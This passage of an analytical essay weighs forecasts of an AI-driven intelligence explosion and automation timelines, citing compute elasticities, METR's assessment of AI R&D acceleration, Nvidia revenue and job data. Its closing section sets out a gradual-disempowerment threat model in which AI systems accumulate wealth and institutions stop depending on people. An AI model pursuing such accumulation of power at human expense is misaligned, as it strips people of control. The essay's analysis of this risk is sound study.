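A sceptic could answer that only experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs matter, and that a fixed stock of chips limits how many of those can be run. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total computing power, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet software progress hasn't visibly slowed. This is his best argument, though growth in the number of researchers may have partly offset the effect of having fewer experiments, and estimates of software progress are too rough to rule out a modest slowdown.

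Economists' estimates imply that unlimited, extremely intelligent researchers could speed up software progress by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on the estimate. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the shortage of chips hardly matters at first. With ten times today's labour, research input rises 2.8-fold at the bottom of the range and 3.2-fold at the top. With a million times the labour, it rises 24-fold at the bottom and 1,000-fold at the top.

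Erdil and Barnett have no better evidence for their own number, and they admit that they know of no good estimate for AI research. Davidson gives good reasons to distrust 0.7. His case for a particular higher figure is weaker because it rests mostly on intuitions about how much a very intelligent researcher could do with the same chips.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should have started using much more computing power per researcher.

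The estimated elasticity was 2.58. At that value, a fixed stock of chips would not cap research, and an explosion would require only that r exceed 1.

But as models get larger, a realistic experiment needs more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore reran the analysis, treating the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input that mattered. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

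| Elasticity between research labour and computing power | What a software-only explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's share above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

The last requirement is very demanding. If it held, human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider the requirement fairly implausible.

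Neither estimate is reliable. The study has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to fill in many salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. They also had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

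Whitfill then joined Ho in calling for experiments that give researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and compare how much each group improves the software. They also want to test how often an innovation that works in a small model still works in a large one. The first test would give direct evidence about the elasticity, and the second about whether small experiments can replace large ones. But testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, so few organisations outside the AI companies could do it.

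Chips are only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing power used for experiments from the computing power used to run AI researchers and train new models, and also considers shortages of data and human labour. A company could overcome one of these limits and still run into another.

### How far apart are the two sides?

The two sides' probabilities are closer than you would expect from their arguments. Erdil calls his own arguments against a software-only explosion "not very strong" and thinks that, if they fail, such an explosion is about as likely as not.

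| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Within a decade, software progress runs ten times as fast for at least a few months while computing power at most doubles | about 10% |
| Davidson | Effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware | 10–40% |
| Ho | Software efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year after AI research is automated | about 15% |

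Erdil and Barnett cite a rate of software improvement of three to four times a year. If that rate sped up tenfold for a full year, software would improve by a factor of between about 60,000 and a million. Erdil and Davidson are therefore describing similar speeds, though Erdil requires a shorter burst.

Erdil's 10% also reflects the possibility that AI won't be able to do a researcher's job within ten years. He gave about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work by then, and he expects AI research to be about as hard to automate. If a tenfold acceleration requires AI that capable, his figures imply about a one in three chance of the acceleration once such AI arrives. Davidson says he finds it hard to know whether he disagrees with Epoch AI's overall conclusion.

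They disagree about what happens before then. Erdil wrote in April 2025 that he expected no substantial acceleration in software progress until AI had automated much of the economy. By late 2026 there was evidence on this point.

### Research speed at Anthropic in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its products in May. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that output was about four times as high, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also said that AI could not yet design and build its own successor.

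More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* calls the real gain in productivity unclear. AI can write programs that are longer than a person would have made them, or run experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. The staff's estimates are a more relevant measure, but people are poor judges of how much a tool has helped them.

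A small METR team looked for the effect in Anthropic's models, spending 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They studied performance data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports their main finding, that the models' abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

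Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests were tasks with clear answers, and AI may improve faster at these than at messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

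Even so, a doubling is a substantial acceleration, and it came long before AI had automated much of the economy, which counts against Erdil's expectation about timing. The doubling is weaker evidence about a software-only explosion, because Erdil's forecast concerned a tenfold acceleration with a nearly fixed stock of chips, and AI companies were still adding chips quickly.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the earlier rate, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said only that it might cross the threshold imminently. Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, adds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

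The elasticity determines whether the speed-up will compound, and the speed-up so far gives little information about that. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI directly speeds up only the research work. Research must therefore have accelerated by more than overall progress. If better software and more computing power each used to provide half of all progress, as their matching growth rates suggest, software progress had to triple for overall progress to double.

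If the staff's estimate is right and AI has in effect quadrupled research labour, the earlier formula with equal weights predicts the following speed-ups:

| Elasticity | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Erdil and Barnett) | 1.8 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 2.3 | 1.7 |

All three predictions for overall progress are within METR's range. An elasticity near zero fits less well, because extra labour would then have helped only if companies had more computing power than their researchers could use. Even at an elasticity of 0.7, we wouldn't expect to see a bottleneck at this stage. We would learn much more from a further tenfold rise in research labour with little growth in computing power.

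### Faster coding and faster progress

Researchers would also learn more if they knew which parts of the work AI has taken over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Denain, Kwon and Ho modelled it on O*NET, the occupational survey that Erdil and Barnett had used for medical scientists. O*NET's entry for computer researchers is too vague to help, since the first task it lists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

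The new list is much more detailed. For example, under running AI systems, it includes separate tasks for watching a training run for problems, keeping large groups of chips working and keeping a product available to customers. Each task gets a score from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task, but a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together.

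The list separates coding from the rest of research and includes judgements that require taste, such as whether to try a promising training method at a larger scale, as distinct tasks. A company could therefore report that AI writes nearly all its experimental code but rarely decides which experiment to run next. A count of merged code would not show this difference.

The scores on Epoch AI's list of tasks are the researchers' own judgements of how much AI automates each one. They don't measure how much faster research progresses as a result, or how much each task limits the whole. If AI did fifty-nine of sixty tasks instantly and the last one still took a month, the project would still take a month. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating research tasks as weak links. In the model, better AI does more research per chip and also reduces the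 share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it doesn't capture the delays a company could still face while its chips ran experiments, even if it had handed every task on the list to AI.

Denain, Kwon and Ho acknowledge that nobody knows which tasks AI must take over to start an explosion. Some tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, may disappear, and AI might make progress by methods unlike those of human researchers. They suggest asking researchers how much AI speeds up each task and sorting companies' records of AI use by task. Combined with the experiments on computing budgets, these data could show whether AI had removed the slowest step in research or only sped up steps that were already faster.

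## Why was the transition expected to be slow, and how have the forecasts fared?

Erdil expected a slow transition because AI lacked several abilities that ordinary jobs require and the world had far too few chips to replace most workers. In April 2025, his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. By December 2026, AI had advanced faster than his argument implied, especially in programming and mathematics, but the US labour market had changed little.

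### Extrapolating Nvidia's sales

No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies and other data centre owners as well as AI developers.

Erdil first estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplied by four to get roughly $30 trillion. He then lowered this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

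In late 2024 Nvidia was selling about $140 billion of products a year, roughly seven doublings short of $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, sales would get there in seven years. Erdil expected growth to slow by about 30% with each doubling, so that each doubling takes 1/0.7 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the total is:

1 + 1.4 + 2.0 + 2.9 + 4.2 + 5.9 + 8.5 ≈ 26 years

If the first takes nine months, the total is 19.5 years, close to Erdil's median. The arithmetic doesn't support his claim that any slowdown would put full automation decades away.

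| Slowdown in growth with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% | 127 years |

The last row roughly describes sales that rise by the same amount every year. Nvidia's sales had grown roughly this way since early 2023, but Erdil thought it too pessimistic to assume this would continue. His 30% is a compromise between that pattern and steady doubling.

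His main precedent for a slowdown is the internet. The revenue of internet companies doubled about every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. This shows that very fast growth can end suddenly, but also that an industry can double in size about ten times first, and AI needed only seven doublings.

The $20 trillion threshold assumes that AI earns about as much as the workers it replaces. If competition cut the price of the work to a tenth of today's wages, the threshold would fall to $2 trillion, which Nvidia would reach in about seven years even with the 30% slowdown. The revenue forecast therefore holds only if AI workers are expensive at first, which Erdil argues separately.

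### Comparing chips with brains

Erdil thinks AI will go quickly from being able to do a task to doing it far more cheaply than a person mainly when people are naturally bad at the task. Many people assume this will happen with tasks in general. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at multi-step work such as researching a report. He therefore expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much computation as the people who do it now.

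He assumes, as he did with Besiroglu, that a brain does about 10^15 calculations a second. If hardware keeps getting cheaper at its recent pace, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 calculations in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year on computing would then buy:

3 × 10^20 × 10^13 ÷ (3 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 10^26 calculations a second

This is about ten times the combined capacity of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10^21 calculations a second, equivalent to four million brains.

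The comparison sets a high bar because it counts the brains of people who don't work remotely, such as children, pensioners and bricklayers. The date also depends on how quickly the stock of chips grows. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin says the world's available computing power is tripling every year. At that rate it would reach 10^26 calculations a second in early 2034, not 2045. But Wiblin also says the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year, so the tripling may not last.

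### The abilities AI lacked

Erdil and Besiroglu base their expectations about which work is hard for AI on Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI tends to do badly at things people find easy and well at things they find hard. Perception and movement evolved over a far longer period than the abilities used in chess or algebra. Engineers find these older skills difficult to reproduce, even though people hardly notice using them.

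Besiroglu told Patel that AI had gained a major ability about once every three years: first playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning about mathematics and code. He thought it might still need three more, which would take nine years at the old pace: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting on its own, and combining sight and sound with text as people do. But each earlier ability had required roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power, and he expected only another three or four tenfold increases, enough for about one more ability, before AI hardware consumed a sizeable share of world output.

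Patel objected that reasoning had proved easy to add once good language models existed. Besiroglu answered that it looked easy only in hindsight, after years of work on hardware, data and training methods. Both could be right, and a count of past breakthroughs is weak evidence of how hard the next one will be.

A month before his 20-year forecast, Erdil (2025) warned in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that people who judge AI by its present abilities tend to underestimate it. He pointed to a 2016 table of AI's important abilities that left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. For tasks that AI couldn't yet do, he preferred to reason from the human brain, which shows that an efficient learning method exists.

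Evolution found that method using at most 10^45 calculations, while AI developers had used perhaps 10^30. If the computation needed to find an equally good method lies between these figures, with each of the 15 tenfold steps equally likely, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three steps and give a 20% chance of success. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the model, but said the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher than 10%, because extra computing power can make up for a worse method. The calculation is very rough, but it shows that Erdil, the group's most cautious forecaster, took early automation seriously.

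### Is the delay in the AI or in its users?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, also expect a slow transition, because they think businesses, hospitals and governments will take a long time to change how they work. Erdil instead expects most of the delay to come from AI itself, and thinks people overstate the obstacles to deploying it. In April 2025 he noted that a shortage of computing power was probably limiting the use of AI more than any shortage of customers.

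Suppose that AI becomes able to run a hospital's billing office. Erdil's view implies that the hospital will start using it fairly soon, provided there are enough chips. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that the hospital may spend years reorganising its records, renegotiating contracts and deciding who is responsible for mistakes. The two explanations predict different outcomes only once AI can do the job.

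Programming provided a test in late 2025. Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October, but two months later compared them to a powerful alien tool. In between, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, which could finish substantial programming projects without constant supervision. Tens of thousands of programmers adopted it within weeks, and by May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion. The rapid adoption made it clear that the AI's limitations had caused the earlier delay. At least for work as tidy as programming, AI also became able to act on its own only months after Besiroglu had listed this as something it might still need years to learn.

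Programmers, however, can adopt new tools more easily than most workers. They can install a tool in minutes and test its work immediately, and they rarely need a regulator's permission. Evidence from other office work is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI test built from realistic tasks in many occupations, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. Narayanan and Kapoor could attribute this gap to slow adoption. Epoch AI's article instead attributes it to the test, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, unlike most real work.

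The two sides also disagree about what will eventually happen to programmers. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code but that most engineers would keep their jobs for a while, as they did when compilers took over writing machine code. Engineers would spend more time planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. The job would disappear only when AI could do almost everything a person does at a computer, so software engineering might be one of the first white-collar jobs AI starts to automate and one of the last it finishes automating.

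Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about the present in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay that Willison (2026) links to. But they also predict that AI won't replace software engineers in the future, while Erdil and his co-founders expect AI to take over the remaining tasks once developers can train it in simulated workplaces as complicated as real ones. Mechanize set out to build these simulated workplaces.

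### AI revenue since the forecast

Nvidia's growth has sped up since Erdil made his forecast.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth over a year earlier | Revenue at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 62% | $228 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 106% | $385 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | $463 billion |

According to Nvidia's own results, its sales rose about 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings, over the two years to October 2026. That total is almost exactly what Erdil's slowing curve predicts if the first doubling takes a year. But Nvidia grew faster in the second year than in the first, when growth on his curve should have been slowing.

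Nvidia's sales growth may still slow. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that it forecasts growth of about 75% for its 2028 financial year. At that rate, sales would double in about 15 months instead of 12.

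Chip sales partly reflect what investors hope AI will earn later. AI developers' revenue is a better measure of what customers will pay now, and it has grown even faster. Wiblin says that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the six months before his July episode, and was on track to exceed $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post from 2026, points out that Anthropic grew about 800% in 2025 and then sped up despite its much higher revenue, whereas Erdil's method assumes that growth slows as revenue rises. The post also predicts that Anthropic's growth will slow, but says it could still be tenfold a year for some time.

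Erdil made a more specific prediction about revenue per chip. In early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each Nvidia H100 or equivalent. That figure hadn't grown since ChatGPT's release in 2022, although AI had become much more capable. He saw no reason to expect it to rise dramatically before AI had automated the whole economy, and thought it might fall by 2030.

So far this prediction looks wrong. If two leading companies' revenue grows eightfold a year while the world's computing power triples, income per chip is probably rising quickly, unless the two have just taken chips and customers from everyone else. Rental prices suggest they haven't. The cost of a given amount of computing power usually falls by about 30% a year, but Wiblin reports that the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% in the six months after coding agents became popular. The increase also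 supports Erdil's broader point that a shortage of computing power holds AI back.

When Patel asked Besiroglu what would persuade him that full automation was closer than he thought, Besiroglu said $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI would not change his mind much, but $500 billion would. OpenAI and Anthropic together were heading for less than half of the $500 billion.

His other test was for AI to download and finish a game released after its training ended. AI could not prepare for such a game by reading guides to it. Erdil mentioned that Claude knew how to get through Mount Moon, a cave in Pokémon Red, and could have advised a lost player, but still got stuck there for 48 hours. According to Epoch AI's article, agents had become much better at Pokémon by February 2026. This is progress on turning knowledge into action, but it doesn't satisfy Besiroglu's test, because the internet is full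 of advice about Pokémon.

### Freelance projects and routine computer work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring remote work. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* said that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%, about twice the score of the other leading models it listed.

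Steady improvement can produce what looks like a sudden leap. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 69% to 92% raises its chance of finishing the project from 2.5% to over 40%. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found this kind of steady progress on shorter tasks. On text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They project success rates of 88 to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, though only at a minimally sufficient quality.

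A freelance project is still easier to hand over to AI than a job, because the client has written down what they want and the freelancer doesn't need to know the company's history. An average success rate can also hide tasks that AI never gets right. According to a METR rule of thumb that Wiblin cites, if AI succeeds half the time on a set of tasks, it always succeeds on about a third of them, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. An employer can have AI retry the tasks it sometimes fails, but needs a person for the ones it always fails.

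Everyday computer work has been one of AI's weak points, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. To publish an article, one writer at Epoch AI has to move it from Google Docs to both the institute's website and the newsletter service Substack, a tedious job that takes about two hours. Early in 2026 the writer tried two AI agents on the easier part, Substack, and both struggled. Claude couldn't copy the whole text, so it read it one screenshot at a time instead. ChatGPT's agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of managing the whole job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

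The article also cites METR's finding that AI can handle software tasks 40 to 100 times longer than the visual computer tasks it can handle. An AI that could do five hours of programming could do only three to eight minutes of clicking around a screen. But the length of both kinds of task was doubling about twice a year, and at that rate computer use is only about three years behind programming. This is a serious problem for a forecast of 20 years, unless progress slows or the hardest parts of office work are ones nobody has measured yet.

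### Jobs and software releases

Employment figures show little sign of mass displacement. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 0.1% of the US labour force. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the previous trend.

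Some occupations have begun to shrink. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centres employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. But low unemployment in 2026 fits almost every forecast in this debate and counts only against predictions of mass unemployment by now. It is consistent with Erdil's forecast of full automation around 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption, and even a forecast that AI will automate most office work by 2030.

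Studies of software development help explain why large gains in one kind of work have had such a small effect overall. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Each developer did submit twice as many code changes, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't keep up with coding activity either.

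Weak links can explain most of this gap. Suppose that making software takes coding and other work, such as deciding what to build, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If coding makes up a third of the total and rises by 180% while the rest stays the same, output rises by only 27%. This is close to the measured 30% partly by luck, because 180% was the top of the range and nobody knows the true elasticity. Some of the extra code may also have been for products that weren't finished yet. Still, the studies fit Erdil and his co-founders' prediction that engineers would remain necessary after AI took over most of the coding.

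### Mathematicians before office workers

Erdil and Barnett expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could do all of a researcher's job. In mathematics, AI made its most impressive advances while ordinary workers still had their jobs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by the user djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

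These results overturn what Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel in April 2025. Besiroglu said that AI could solve problems that someone had neatly separated from their context, but was poor at finding new ways to think about a subject. Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. He thought the models relied mostly on their vast knowledge and were not usually creative. A proof doesn't always need a new concept, but it is hard to believe that AI solved dozens of famous problems by relying on memory. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems.

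The claim about the order of automation partly holds because Erdil and Barnett distinguish abstract reasoning from a whole research job. Mathematics is close to pure abstract reasoning, so by their account it should be among the first sciences to be automated. Erdil argued in his March 2025 article that scientific reasoning is exposed to automation because people never evolved efficient methods for it, whereas they did for seeing and moving. In Erdil and Barnett's table, most of medical scientists' tasks need more than reasoning. Mathematicians also choose problems, teach and judge which results matter. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude outpaced him near the end.

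But the guidance is shrinking. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of a major result in theoretical computer science with no human input. The distinction also makes the ordering claim very hard to refute. As long as one part of a job still needs a person, Erdil and Barnett can say that AI hasn't automated the whole job, even if it produces nearly all the discoveries.

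The order in which AI's effects arrive matters more for economic growth and science than whether particular job titles survive. Mathematicians were feeling the effects by autumn 2026, when no comparable shock had reached office workers in general. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), and about 70% said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months.

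Erdil and Barnett's ordering has therefore failed for mathematics in the most important sense. It could still hold for medicine, chemistry and other sciences that depend on laboratories, where a correct idea is only the start of the work. Their claim that research would account for a small part of AI's economic value has also held up. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to gross world product, while companies pay billions of dollars for AI that writes ordinary software.

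### Have the forecasters changed their dates?

None of the three founders of Mechanize appears to have published a new date for full automation since 2025. FutureSearch's April 2026 comparison of forecasts, *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, includes Erdil and Besiroglu but describes no recent revision by either. According to the comparison, every forecaster who changed their estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

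In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Erdil's forecast for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs had moved earlier since 2023, while that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, had moved later. Erdil's 2025 dates are also hard to reconcile. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for US growth above 5% as 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after his date for the full automation of remote work. If broad automation causes growth to speed up, growth should pass 5% well before automation is complete. Either he shortened his timeline between the two interviews, or he expected a long delay that his written forecast doesn't explain.

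Forecasters who already expected fast progress now expect it sooner. Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. These estimates rely heavily on coding, where AI can check its own work, so they are weaker evidence about remote work in general.

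Erdil's revenue method gives some idea of how far he should revise his forecast. Nvidia's sales, now running at $463 billion a year, would need to double another 5.4 times to reach $20 trillion.

| Assumption | Nvidia's sales reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| Sales keep doubling every year | 2032 |
| Next doubling takes 15 months, then growth slows by 20% per doubling | 2038 |
| Next doubling takes 15 months, then growth slows by 30% per doubling | 2044 |

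Under Erdil's original assumption about slowing growth, the answer has barely changed. The argument for an earlier date is based on what AI can now do, particularly the rise in completed freelance projects and the short lag in computer use, which make a 30% chance of full automation by 2035 look too low. The strongest argument for the later date is Erdil's strict definition, which requires AI to do everything a person can do remotely. The last few tasks could take far longer than the first two-fifths of freelance projects did.

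## Would a gradual transition leave people in control?

A gradual transition would not by itself leave people in control, and some of the broad-automation gradualists say so. Erdil expects AI systems to drive most of the economy eventually, and Barnett thinks people will probably end up with less than 1% of world income. Researchers who fear for humanity's future predict much the same. The two sides disagree about whether people would still be safe and prosperous afterwards, and whether losing control would be a catastrophe even if they were.

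### Richer people with a smaller share

Suppose the population stays the same and the economy grows by 30% a year, while people's total income grows by only 3% a year after inflation. People receive all the income at first, but a growing share goes to AI systems.

| Years | People's income | Total output | People's share | Share of output equal to people's income today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
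| 10 | 1.3 | 14 | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 190 | 0.95% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 2,600 | 0.09% | 0.04% |

After ten years, people are a third richer, but their share of income has fallen to about a tenth of what it was. After twenty, they are 80% richer but receive less than 1% of all income. Supporting everyone at today's standard of living becomes very cheap, but people have less and less economic power to insist on it.

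This gap arises because the example assumes that AI systems come to hold wealth of their own. Automation alone doesn't produce it. If people owned all the AI systems and reinvested the profits, their income could grow as fast as the economy, though most of it might go to a few owners.

Higher average income also doesn't guarantee that people can afford necessities. If a household rents its land for a tenth of its income and rents rise as fast as the economy, then after ten years the same land would cost slightly more than the household's entire income, while a household that owned its land would be rich.

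*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people keep their wealth or get richer but lose economic influence. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they depended on human work and cooperation. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the dependence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI could end this dependence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

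Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US output. People have that money mainly because companies need their work. If AI does a job more cheaply, a company that keeps its workers loses customers to one that replaces them. A company that has people check every decision may also be too slow to compete. When a job looks likely to disappear, fewer people train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate it.

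Wages might rise at first, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. The early years could therefore be misleadingly comfortable. As people's incomes shrink relative to the economy, businesses have less reason to serve them, and strikes and boycotts lose their force.

Culture has depended on people to pass on ideas and customs, so those that ruined a community tended to disappear along with it. This never prevented murderous ideologies, but it limited how long the worst could last. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, harmful ideas could keep spreading without any human community to sustain them.

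The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later AI models. Some models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the sharing, so the example shows only that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through culture. Even so, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes responding to the paper, accepts the general point that culture has had to keep people productive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete.

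Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, and guards can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could generate most tax revenue, watch the population, run weapons and draft laws, so a government could manage without its citizens' cooperation.

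The closest precedent is the "rentier state", which gets much of its revenue from oil or similar sources and depends less on taxing its people. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore everyone else. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs its workers and soldiers.

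These institutions normally keep one another in check, but Kulveit and colleagues think that repairing one could weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would make up for lost wages but leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

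The argument depends on institutions no longer needing people. *What will remain for people to do* argues that some paid work would survive even if AI were more productive at every task. People could specialise in the work where their disadvantage was smallest, some customers would prefer a person, and some decisions seem to call for human moral judgement.

People could keep their jobs and still lose power. If the last human workers were therapists and waiters, a strike would inconvenience their customers but leave the rest of the economy unaffected. Judges and military officers who kept real authority over AI systems would be much better able to protect everyone else.

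### Control that exists only on paper

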